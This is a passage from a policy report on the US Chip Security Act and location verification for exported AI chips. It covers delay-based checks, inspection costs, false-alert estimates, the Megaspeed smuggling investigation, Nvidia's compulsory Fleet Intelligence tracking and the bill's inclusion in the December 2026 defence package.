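"Potentially infeasible" is the hardest of Neuffer's descriptions to defend, because Nvidia, the SIA's best-known member, had already built a version of the mechanism. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Foster later said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could implement the bill's measures. But the SIA also represents smaller chip designers, which can't necessarily do what Nvidia can. Each would have to create similar software for its own chips or pay someone else to do it.

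### Companies with tracking to sell

In February 2026, the American Security Fund (ASF) and GeoComply, a location-checking company with a commercial interest in the technology, published their case for delay-based checks. They argued that smugglers can keep declaring false destinations because exporters have no technical means of checking where the chips went.

That description of the problem is fair, but GeoComply was also advertising a solution. On its page *Location verification for export controls*, the company offers to help exporters' compliance teams "detect chip smuggling" and invites them to book a demonstration. If Congress required location checks, many more exporters would need to buy something like this.

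In June 2026, six companies in the tracking business sent congressional leaders a letter supporting the bill. According to NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*, they predicted that better verification would bring American chipmakers "increased sales, faster export approvals, larger transactions" and access to new markets. They reasoned that customers and manufacturers would be more confident that they were complying with the rules.

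The letter is useful evidence that several companies thought they could provide the service, but much weaker evidence about chip sales. No version of the bill guarantees faster approvals, and the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) expected BIS to deny more licences under the bill. The chipmakers' association opposed the bill, even though chipmakers would gain most from extra sales. Chipmakers could have been mistaken about their own interests, but they had more reason than the tracking companies to judge the effect on sales correctly.

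Nvidia's product supports the claim that companies can build location verification, but nobody has yet shown that it works for millions of chips with uncooperative owners. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which doesn't sell tracking, therefore overstates the evidence when it calls the method "proven technology" that companies can deploy at scale.

### CSET compares the options

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, made the most systematic comparison in a 2026 study called *Tracking AI Chips*, by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, interviewed Feldgoise about the results. The researchers considered five kinds of method:

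- physical inspections, in which someone visits the site
- mail-in inspections, in which the owner presumably sends hardware to an inspector
- video inspections
- inventory management tools, which keep a record of an operator's equipment
- geolocation, which includes satellite positioning, delay-based checks, and *topology-based* methods that estimate a chip's location from the networks it connects to

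CSET judged each method on whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and delay-based checks met all four criteria. The others weren't secure enough, and some also had problems with accuracy or verifiability. A video inspection, for example, seems insecure because the person holding the camera chooses what to show.

The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the two remaining methods. In each, they modelled what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would probably detect. Physical inspections didn't detect more diverted chips per dollar than the other method in any scenario.

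That result is so one-sided that the conclusion doesn't depend on one particular choice of numbers, but it could still depend on assumptions that all the scenarios share. Running a model ten million times doesn't measure how many smugglers would find a cheap way round the check. Feldgoise acknowledged that delay-based checks have "serious limitations", and said that nobody can know exactly how much smuggling the extra costs would deter.

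CSET recommended that BIS initially let companies use any method that meets all four criteria. On its *export controls* page, it wrote that it expected the best system to combine delay-based checks with a small number of physical inspections, which would be especially useful for following up suspicious results.

Huizenga's June amendment is more lenient because it would also accept written certifications from companies that satisfy Commerce. Such certifications weren't among the five kinds of method Feldgoise listed, and it is hard to see how a written assurance alone could pass a security test that inventory software fails.

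### Why inspections cost more

IAPS estimated in 2024 that a delay-based system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. That is plausible for the server network itself, because landmark servers can be ordinary computers and IAPS thought several dozen would be enough. Once the servers are running, checking another thousand chips costs almost nothing.

Staff would cost more than the technology. The CBO's estimate includes ten extra BIS employees at an average of $240,000 each, or $2.4 million a year, which is more than twice the IAPS figure for several years of technology. Officials would also have to investigate the chips that failed location checks.

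Every inspection requires staff. BIS officers abroad each do about 150 end-use checks a year. At $240,000 per officer, that comes to $1,600 a check, and officers stationed abroad probably cost more. If the exported chips were spread over 1,000 sites, visiting each site once a year would take about seven officers and $1.6 million. A chip that disappeared at a random time would go unnoticed for six months on average, assuming the next visit caught it. Monthly visits would cut the average delay to about two weeks but take 80 officers and about $19 million a year.

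A daily signal is cheaper than inspections and could flag a problem within days. But it can't show what is inside a box, or whether an operator is breaking the law or just has a broken network card. Inspectors can check both, so a few of them might add more to a delay-based system than they would achieve alone.

Rehman, who says she has no legal experience, points out that the "periodic" audits in the committee's text could mean visits at regular, predictable times. She argues that inspections have to be random or at very short notice, as in nuclear inspections, because otherwise the operator can move things before the inspector arrives. The smugglers Gregory Allen described also used advance warning to put copied serial numbers on other machines. An inspector could defeat that trick by choosing chips at random and having each sign a fresh number on the spot.

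### Declarations, fingerprints and neighbours

Company declarations are the cheapest alternative. They work for machines that never go online and don't require giving outsiders access to a secure data centre. But a declaration is only as reliable as the company making it. A large cloud company has a lot to lose by lying and its own reasons to keep count of its chips, while a front company that smugglers set up to buy chips would readily sign a false declaration.

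Hardware fingerprinting guards against the use of a stolen private key by identifying the chip itself. But Tee and Happel tested it only on a small scale, and a system for export controls would need an extremely low rate of false matches.

Suppose one chip in 10,000 could pass for a missing chip. An owner with 1,000 other chips would then have about a 10 per cent chance of finding a substitute (1 − (1 − 1/10,000)¹⁰⁰⁰). A test on a few dozen chips would almost certainly not reveal that problem. The fingerprints would also have to stay recognisable as the chips aged. Even a perfect fingerprint wouldn't show where a chip was without a timed reply, so fingerprinting can only supplement the delay measurement.

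Semiconductor Engineering describes another approach, in which machines installed together regularly confirm that their neighbours are still there. According to one expert, a smuggler would then have to move essentially the whole group. This could detect a front company that resells a tenth of its servers, but not one that moves all of them.

| Method | What it can establish | Can it check a chip that is offline? | Main weakness |
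|---|---|---|---|
| Delay-based check | The chip's key is within a certain distance of a server | No | Someone may extract the key or keep the chip silent |
| Site inspection | The chips an inspector examined were there that day | Yes | Few inspectors, and operators can prepare for announced visits |
| Company declaration | The company says its chips are accounted for | Yes | Depends on the company's honesty |
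| Hardware fingerprint | The chip replying is probably the original one | No, unless an inspector tests it on site | Only small tests so far, and it needs another method to find the location |
| Neighbour check | Machines are still together | Possibly, over a local network | Doesn't notice if the whole group moves |

### A thousand alerts a day

Delay-based checks would produce false alarms even if every owner were honest, because networks fail, servers restart and technicians unplug equipment. *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, a May 2025 opinion piece in Tech Policy Press, cited false positives and the burden on law-abiding companies as reasons to reject tracking.

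A simple example gives an idea of the scale. Suppose the government required daily checks on one million exported chips, and 0.1 per cent of them failed each day for harmless reasons:

1,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000 false alerts a day

BIS would have to sort through 365,000 alerts a year if it received all of these. It completed 1,840 end-use checks in fiscal 2025, fewer than the number of alerts it would receive in two days.

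Most of the alerts would be false. If smugglers diverted 10,000 of the million chips over a year, an average of 27 would disappear each day. There would be about 1,000 false alerts a day alongside those 27 genuine ones, so fewer than 3 per cent of new alerts would point to smuggling. With 100,000 diverted chips, the share would be about 21 per cent. Smuggling on that scale is conceivable, since Tavenner cites an estimate of more than 450,000 chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025.

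BIS could reduce false alerts by waiting until a chip had failed its check three days in a row. If each day's failures were independent, a chip that had not been diverted would fail on three particular consecutive days with a probability of 0.001³, or one in a billion. Among a million chips, that would produce about one false alert every 1,000 days. A diverted chip that did not respond would still fail all three checks, so waiting would delay the alert by only two days.

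Real failures aren't independent. A broken server stays broken until someone repairs it, and a data centre may shut down part of a building for months. If 100 of each day's 1,000 failures were lasting, the operator would still have 100 cases a day to explain. But failures often come in groups, which makes them easier to sort. A damaged cable might cut off 5,000 chips at once, and the operator could explain them all in one phone call.

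Companies would probably do most of this sorting, because Huizenga's amendment, in the House Rules Committee text, gives them a reasonable time to investigate or fix a fault before they must report to BIS. This would spare BIS most reports caused by restarts and loose cables. It would also mean that companies investigate suspicious cases first, and some might not want to find a violation.

The 0.1 per cent rate in this example is an assumption. The real rate could be ten times higher or lower, and it would largely determine how many people BIS needed. Nvidia already monitors more than 100,000 GPUs and presumably knows how often they stop reporting, so Commerce could ask it for those figures as part of the assessment that Huizenga's amendment requires.

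### Before the first reply

A delay-based check can't work until the chip is online, and a shell company may send servers to China without plugging them in. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* notes that chips are hard to track during shipping or in warehouses, and proposes using several kinds of verification together.

A deadline for each chip's first reply could reduce this gap. If a buyer received 500 GPUs in March and none had replied by June, someone could ask to see them. Many honest buyers would miss the deadline too, because data centres often open late and companies sometimes buy spare chips. But the seller would at least have a short list of deliveries to ask about.

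If the chip stops replying afterwards, that is just as ambiguous, since the owner may have sold or scrapped it legally. Deliberately slowing the replies is of limited use to a smuggler because, as Mulligan explains, the extra delay makes the area of possible locations suspiciously wide.

### Owners who can open the box

The people a location check is meant to catch have physical possession of the chip, possibly for years. They can take it apart, study its firmware and hire experts. No known design is guaranteed to withstand that indefinitely, but CSET's case for location checks doesn't require it. Feldgoise argued that the checks would help even if they only made smugglers spend money to get around them.

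How much location verification would hinder smugglers depends on whether they have to defeat it on each chip separately. If an attack cost $1 million to develop and then worked on every chip of the same model, a smuggler with 10,000 chips would spend $100 per chip, a small fraction of the $27,000 that Chinese companies reportedly agreed to pay for an H200. If the smuggler instead had to spend $5,000 in a laboratory on each chip, preparing the same 10,000 chips would cost $50 million. Small smugglers would probably give up, and big ones would make less money.

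Chip designers should therefore worry most about attacks that are cheap to repeat. Under the bill introduced in 2025, Commerce would consider the cost of defeating a mechanism on a large scale only for the later, more advanced mechanisms. That cost would be worth considering for the first location checks too.

### After the chips have gone

Even a location check that works perfectly detects a diversion only after it has happened. By then the chips may be in China, where American officials can't seize them. A system that only verifies location also wouldn't stop the chips from working.

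The information is still useful if the smuggler wants to buy more. Front companies with real data centres order repeatedly, so evidence from the first shipment could stop the second. It could also lead investigators to the distributor and other customers. A shell company that places one order and disappears has less to fear, although its supplier might be more careful next time.

On 1 October 2026, US authorities arrested a man they accused of sending more than $300 million worth of GPU servers to China with paperwork that listed Malaysia and Singapore as the destinations. El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) presents the case as one reason for American interest in tracking chips. If the accusation is true and the servers left in several shipments, an unanswered location check on the first shipment might have helped prevent some of the others.

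### The right place, the wrong user

IAPS distinguishes three things a government may want to verify: where a chip is, who is using it, and what they are using it for. A location check deals only with the first. To use an example from the opinion piece in Tech Policy Press, a GPU in Singapore would send the same timed reply whether it was running ordinary cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China.

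This limitation is serious because renting chips abroad appears to be at least as important to China as smuggling them. ChinaTalk estimates that China gets about two-fifths of its AI computing power by renting chips in other countries. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips was about a third. The two estimates use different methods, so adding them wouldn't give a reliable total. Perfect location checks might even encourage renting, because a Chinese company that could no longer buy smuggled chips would have more reason to rent legal ones.

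Location checks do not show who is using a chip, so other rules have to cover the users. In November 2026, BIS limited how much computing power foreign data centres could rent to Chinese companies. ChinaTalk's discussion of the rule raised the possibility that this business would move from Johor, in Malaysia, to northern Virginia, because the rule did not apply to data centres in the US. Chips in Virginia would pass any location check, even if Chinese companies were renting them.

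## Nvidia shifts and the bill enters the defence package (November and December 2026)

In early November 2026, the Chip Security Act was in a proposed amendment to a defence bill that the Senate still hadn't debated. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had backed the act unanimously. But a year earlier, the White House had supported Nvidia's successful effort to strip another chip bill, the GAIN AI Act, from the final package. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which supports the chip bills, said the remaining hurdle was "getting the White House onboard", according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China’s access*.

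Democrats won the House in that month's midterm elections. This made Gregory Meeks the likely chairman of the Foreign Affairs Committee from January, as Cyprus Mail's *US lawmakers question Nvidia’s export control oversight after lawyer interview* (2026) notes. The result probably changed the bill's prospects only a little, because both parties already supported it. The calendar mattered more, because unfinished bills expire when a new Congress meets in January. If the defence package left this one out, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it and take it back through the committees.

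### Megaspeed and Nvidia's chief executive

The larger change came from an investigation into one of Nvidia's customers, Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company. C4ADS linked Megaspeed to $4.6 billion of hardware purchases, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. US authorities began investigating in 2024 whether the company had smuggled some of its Nvidia chips to China, and Singapore is investigating too. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

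By 9 November, Jensen Huang had confirmed a relationship with Alice Huang (not a relative), a former Megaspeed executive. US officials accuse her of links to Chinese intelligence, an allegation that is unproven and that China denies. For the bill, it mattered more whether Nvidia knew where Megaspeed's chips were.

Huang told reporters around the start of November that Nvidia had studied all of Megaspeed's deployments and "counted every one" of its GPUs. Bloomberg then reported that the Megaspeed sales Nvidia had disclosed to the US government were about 50,000 chips short, according to Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026), a second-hand account. Bloomberg also found Malaysian trade records listing at least 17,544 Nvidia GB300 processors imported by Megaspeed in November 2025. Nvidia says it stopped all sales and shipments to the company in June 2025. Both the records and Nvidia's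 statement may be right, because Nvidia sells mostly to server makers, and Megaspeed could have bought from one of them or from a reseller.

In Business Today's *How Nvidia's AI chips are reaching China despite US export curbs*, Huang says Nvidia suspended shipments after it visited a Malaysian data centre and wasn't allowed to open certain boxes. A delay-based check wouldn't have revealed what was in the boxes, because a boxed chip is switched off and can't reply. But it would have given Nvidia a list of the chips that had never replied, and Nvidia could have asked to see those chips.

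Huang resigned on 12 November. The board brought him back 11 days later, after the White House intervened and Vice President JD Vance phoned board members to urge his return, according to an NPR report in KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026).

These events helped the bill's supporters in Congress. On 9 November, Elizabeth Warren and Jim Banks called for action on the chip bills in the defence package, and Foster wrote the next day that it was time to get his bill "across the finish line". MacKenzie thought siding with Nvidia against Congress would now hurt the White House. The White House's efforts to get Huang reinstated suggest that it still remained close to the company. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, expected a bargain in which Trump got Huang back at Nvidia and lawmakers got more control over chips. He gave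 at least a couple of the measures up to a 65 per cent chance of passing, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). There is no public evidence that anyone made such a bargain.

### Commerce and the company it regulates

The investigations also raised doubts about the Commerce Department, which would write the Act's rules. The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* describes a House Foreign Affairs Committee summary of testimony by Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, about the conditions on H200 sales to China. According to the summary, Commerce showed Nvidia its proposed conditions in early 2026. Nvidia asked Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps other Chinese companies for comments, and Teter then described their position to US agencies on a call. It isn't clear whether Commerce adopted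 any of their changes. BIS says agencies routinely discuss licence conditions with companies.

The committee also said BIS head Jeffrey Kessler had allowed Teter to speak to the officials investigating Megaspeed. They told him it would be "highly unusual" to share information about an open case. The Justice Department took over the investigation soon afterwards. Commerce denies that Kessler ordered anyone to share information, and Nvidia says it was trying to help stop illegal shipments.

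This matters for the Chip Security Act because its recent versions give Commerce so much discretion. Under Huizenga's amendment of June 2026, for example, the department would have to require only the mechanisms it had itself recommended. Commerce needs to ask chipmakers what they can build, but a company that can negotiate the conditions on H200 sales can also negotiate how often its chips' locations must be verified.

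The president's support might not settle the matter either. Caputo and Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* on 11 November that Trump had three times approved curbs on Nvidia's chip sales to China while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick stalled.

### What Nvidia said in private

On the day Huang resigned, MIT Technology Review published Foster's account of his technical discussions with Nvidia. He said its representatives had told him they could implement the bill's safeguards, and recalled them saying "yeah, of course we can do this", according to a summary in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). They never put this in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond when the magazine asked it to confirm the account. The claim therefore rests on the memory of Foster, one of the bill's sponsors.

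Semafor reported almost the opposite the next day. According to Freedom Bunker's account of the report, former congressional staffers said Nvidia had told them in 2025 that it couldn't meet the requirement to locate its chips. They recalled Nvidia arguing that tracking would require entirely new technology and would be easy to fool. One said the committee had spent six months countering what Nvidia had told other offices.

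Both accounts can be true, since Nvidia may have been talking about different requirements. The bill of May 2025 called for location verification on every covered chip within 180 days. The committee text of March 2026 would also allow site audits, which are much easier for a chipmaker to promise. It is unclear from the summaries of Foster's interview when his discussions took place or which text they concerned. Nvidia's technology also developed during 2025, and by December the company had been demonstrating location software privately for some months.

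The two groups may also have meant different things by "can". An engineer who has located a cooperative customer's chip can truthfully say that the technology works, and a lobbyist can still be right to warn that a smuggler might fake the result. No public test has yet addressed that risk.

The claim about entirely new technology is much harder to defend. Independent experts told Reuters in May 2025 that Nvidia's chips already had much of the technology needed for tracking, and Nvidia's software uses credentials that the company puts in each GPU at the factory. If the staffers remember correctly, Nvidia was far too pessimistic, whether or not it believed what it said. But the staffers are anonymous, and no document has emerged to support either account.

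When MIT Technology Review asked Nvidia about tracking in early October, the company avoided the question and described diversion as insignificant compared with the computing power China already had, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips provide about a third of that computing power.

### Nvidia makes tracking compulsory

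Nvidia had started to tighten its own rules before Huang resigned. In early November, Bloomberg reported that cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to enrol in Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's software for monitoring data-centre chips, to become official partners. Partners get Nvidia's public endorsement and preferred access to its chips, according to Tom's Hardware.

On 30 November, the day before Huang's first interview with House members, Nvidia announced that it would require non-US neoclouds, companies whose main business is renting out AI chips, to use the Fleet Intelligence software. They will use it to show BIS auditors which chips they have and where the chips are, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery. It said the software already covered more than 100,000 data-centre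 GPUs.

That number is hard to interpret because Nvidia hasn't said how many GPUs the new rule applies to, as Trading Center's *Azioni Nvidia, controlli obbligatori per i neocloud esteri* points out. According to the Malaysian records, Megaspeed alone imported more than a sixth of that number in one month.

The announcement also weakened one of Nvidia's arguments against the bill. In August 2025, the company had defended monitoring software that customers could choose to use, but a foreign neocloud can now refuse only by giving up Nvidia's chips. Nvidia was under heavy political pressure, but it evidently didn't expect the requirement to drive most of these customers to Huawei.

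The table compares Nvidia's programme with the Act, using Huizenga's amendment of June 2026 because negotiators hadn't released the final text by 4 December.

| | Nvidia's programme | The Act, in the June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Neoclouds outside the United States that use Nvidia chips | Exported AI chips for data centres, whoever makes or buys them |
| Who holds the data | Customers and a cloud service run by Nvidia, with audits by BIS | Companies, though Commerce could demand the data and keep a central record |
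| What happens on failure | Nvidia hasn't said | Commerce could require a report to BIS after the company has had time to investigate |
| Does it disable the chip? | No | Not required, but not clearly forbidden |
| Who can end it | Nvidia | Congress, though Commerce could waive requirements under strict conditions |

#### Who is covered

Nvidia's rule could catch smugglers who set up a real cloud company as a front and buy chips in bulk. It does little about a shell company that orders a few servers from a reseller, because that company wouldn't be operating as a neocloud. CNAS considered both smuggling methods important. Nvidia's rule also wouldn't cover universities, ordinary businesses with their own servers, or buyers of AMD chips. The Act's requirements would apply to the chip, whatever type of customer bought it.

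Older chips also have a technical disadvantage. Fleet Intelligence works on Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin chips, but only Blackwell and Rubin support its cryptographic attestation, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). If a data centre uses Hopper chips such as the H100 or H200, Nvidia therefore has weaker evidence that a reading came from the chip it names.

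#### Who holds the data

It is unclear what data Nvidia will receive. Jacobs's *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* describes a system that sends its readings to Nvidia's cloud platform and could let the company notice chips in forbidden regions. But Tom's Hardware reported in November that Nvidia doesn't automatically receive location data from every customer. Nvidia hasn't explained whether customers required to use the software will have to share their location data continuously.

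The difference matters for catching smugglers. If Nvidia received the data every day, it could notice within days that 500 GPUs had stopped reporting. If neoclouds only had to produce the data for an audit, a dishonest one would have time to prepare.

#### What happens on failure

Nvidia has disclosed no timetable, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that it has disclosed no penalties or enforcement procedure either. The software cannot disable a chip, so Nvidia's most obvious sanction is to withhold future supply, which would badly hurt a growing cloud company. But Nvidia would lose sales whenever it did so, and it would itself decide whether a customer's explanation was good enough.

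NVIDIA (2026) introduced the software's general release in May as a way for operators to monitor their GPUs and use them better. It wasn't originally meant for policing customers, but it now has to work even when customers may be trying to deceive it.

Nvidia's programme does have one advantage over the Act, because it can start sooner. Commerce would probably need about a year after enactment just to write its rules.

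### The remote-access rule

Meanwhile, Commerce was trying to deal with chips that never leave their authorised location. On 17 November, it announced limits on shipments of advanced chips to countries including Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where Chinese companies had rented computing power to train AI models. The rule took effect two days later. It requires exporters to get a licence before sending advanced AI chips to a data centre that serves customers in countries barred from buying them, according to eTeknix's *NVIDIA Requires Cloud AI Providers to Reveal GPU Locations*.

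The rule restricts renting indirectly, by controlling where the chips can be shipped. That gives Commerce a lot of leverage over a data centre that wants more chips and probably less over one that already has enough. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* explains that a separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department explicit authority over renting itself.

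Nvidia had warned in July that the proposal could have "a material impact on our business". On 30 November, it said it was applying the new rule worldwide and supported legislation to give the rule a firmer legal basis.

Location checks would make the rule easier to enforce because Commerce could tell if a buyer moved chips from the licensed data centre to another after delivery. It would still need another way to find out who was renting the chips.

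### Huang testifies

On 1 December, Huang answered questions from House members behind closed doors. According to Tribune Online's *Jensen Huang admitted Nvidia chips were diverted to China*, Meeks said afterwards that Huang had acknowledged under oath that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China, reversing his earlier denials. This is a lawmaker's account, but it fits what Huang said in public two days later.

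He was the only witness at the Senate Banking Committee's *Protecting America’s AI Advantage* hearing on 3 December. He denied that Nvidia had sold restricted chips to customers it believed were diverting them. But he no longer argued that the size of Nvidia's machines and its customers' self-interest kept smuggling in check. "No company alone can stop smuggling," he told the senators, saying the problem was too complex. He offered to share information with the government and pointed to the new tracking requirement.

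Huang said the difficulty arose because Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, who build them into systems and sell those to data centres and cloud companies. Nvidia requires its direct customers to follow export rules but knows very little about where the chips go after that. He said there were "all sorts of leakages" along the way.

Resale is a good argument for location checks, because a paper trail becomes less reliable each time someone resells a server, whereas a chip keeps the same private key through every sale. Whoever owns the chip can use it to send a signed reply to a landmark server, even if Nvidia doesn't know who they are. But the checks only work if the final owner installs the software and stays online, which the first buyer's promise can't guarantee.

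Lawmakers also doubted that Nvidia was organised to notice diversion. Meeks said that Huang had named Teter as the person responsible for export compliance, but that Teter, interviewed on 2 December, had said it wasn't really him. If that is right, it's a problem for any reporting duty, because a company can report suspicious chips only if someone there collects the evidence. Nvidia had just created a chief compliance officer post but hadn't announced who would fill it.

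### The agreement of 3 December

Shortly before the Senate hearing began, committee chairman Tim Scott approved including the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act in the final defence package, Bloomberg's Maggie Eastland reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the negotiations. House and Senate leaders had already agreed, and his was the last approval needed. Politico described it as the first time he had signalled support for the chip bills, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His committee had held Cotton's original bill since May 2025.

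As of 4 December 2026, negotiators had not released the text, and there was no record of either chamber voting on the package. Eastland wrote that the release could come within days.

Her report only outlines the final Chip Security Act. Commerce would have to require a "location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism" for advanced AI chips going abroad, to keep them out of countries such as China. Warren described the bills more simply to reporters before the hearing, saying that any chip leaving the country "should be tagged". By Bloomberg's description, though, a company might be able to comply without locating its chips electronically.

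The word "or" could therefore make the Act much weaker. CSET rejected inventory tools used alone as not secure enough, because an operator who controls the records can keep listing a missing chip. Commerce could still insist on a secure method if the text, like the earlier versions, lets it choose which mechanisms to accept.

Bloomberg's sources said the three bills had changed little, but Bloomberg didn't identify which version of the Chip Security Act negotiators started from. The committee text of March 2026, which Rehman quotes, gave Commerce a year to impose chip security mechanisms, in consultation with the State, Defense and Energy departments. Huizenga's June amendment also set a one-year limit for the final rule, but it required a study first and tied the rule to the study's recommendations. If negotiators started from the June text, Commerce would have far more freedom to require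 very little.

Other important details were unknown on 4 December, including whether companies can certify their own chips, when they must report a failed check, and whether the text forbids a kill switch or merely says that nothing in it requires one.

### The steps left

Both chambers still have to pass the package, and anyone who objects to the chip provisions would have to vote against the entire defence bill. Eastland wrote that Scott's approval greatly increased the chances of the three bills becoming law. She also noted that administrations typically lobby for final changes while negotiators reconcile the two chambers' texts, a stage the chip bills had just cleared.

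Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Marketplace that Trump would have to sign the defence bill almost regardless of what was in it, because he wants more military spending and money for the war with Iran. That is probably right, although Trump vetoed the defence bill for fiscal 2021 and Congress overrode him. He has repeatedly supported keeping Blackwell chips from China, a position more consistent with location checks than with unrestricted sales.

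If the package became law in December 2026 with a one-year deadline, the checks might not be compulsory until late 2027. Exporters could ship many chips in the meantime, and earlier versions of the bill would apply to those chips only if someone re-exported or transferred them.

### The case for a defence bill without chips

Opponents still wanted Congress to leave the chip provisions out of the defence package. The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), whose members include Nvidia, argued that the measures could undermine American competitiveness and complicate export-control policy, according to The Straits Times. Tiahrt, the former congressman who regretted voting for the 1998 satellite rules, also opposed including the three bills, because only Congress could undo them once they became law.

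Without the chip provisions, Commerce would still have had broad power over chip exports, which it had just used to restrict shipments to Southeast Asia. It could make location verification a licence condition without a new law, and change the details as the technology improved. Opponents could also point to Nvidia's new requirement as a sign that companies would act voluntarily.

This case is reasonable if Commerce can be relied on to use its powers. But Commerce still hadn't required location checks, though it had been able to since the House Select Committee recommended them in April 2025. Nvidia made tracking compulsory only when Congress was about to question its chief executive and negotiators were deciding whether to include the bill. Without the threat of a law, the company would have much less reason to keep or expand its programme.

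The opponents' complaint about procedure is stronger. Neither chamber had debated the Chip Security Act on the floor, and the negotiators settled its final wording in private. Members may have only days to read it in a huge defence bill. A committee vote and eighteen months of public drafts offer some protection against mistakes, but those drafts differ on basic questions, such as whether Commerce must study the technology before requiring it.

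### Foster's next bill

The Act would let officials learn that a chip had gone to Shenzhen, but not turn it off. According to Infobae, Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require licences to operate advanced processors, and each processor would have to verify its licence before connecting. CNAS proposed something similar in 2024, and Foster's first plan, in May 2025, included a lock that could stop a chip from starting up.

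His announcement partly vindicates the critics who warned that location checks would lead to stronger controls, since one of the Act's main sponsors now says he wants them. But he is proposing them in a separate bill, which Congress would have to debate and pass. His party will control the House, though he would also need the Senate and either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

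Nvidia's warnings about kill switches would apply much more to that bill than to a location check. Foster would have to explain what happens to a hospital or data centre whose licence lapses through a clerical error, and how to stop a hacker from revoking thousands of licences at once.
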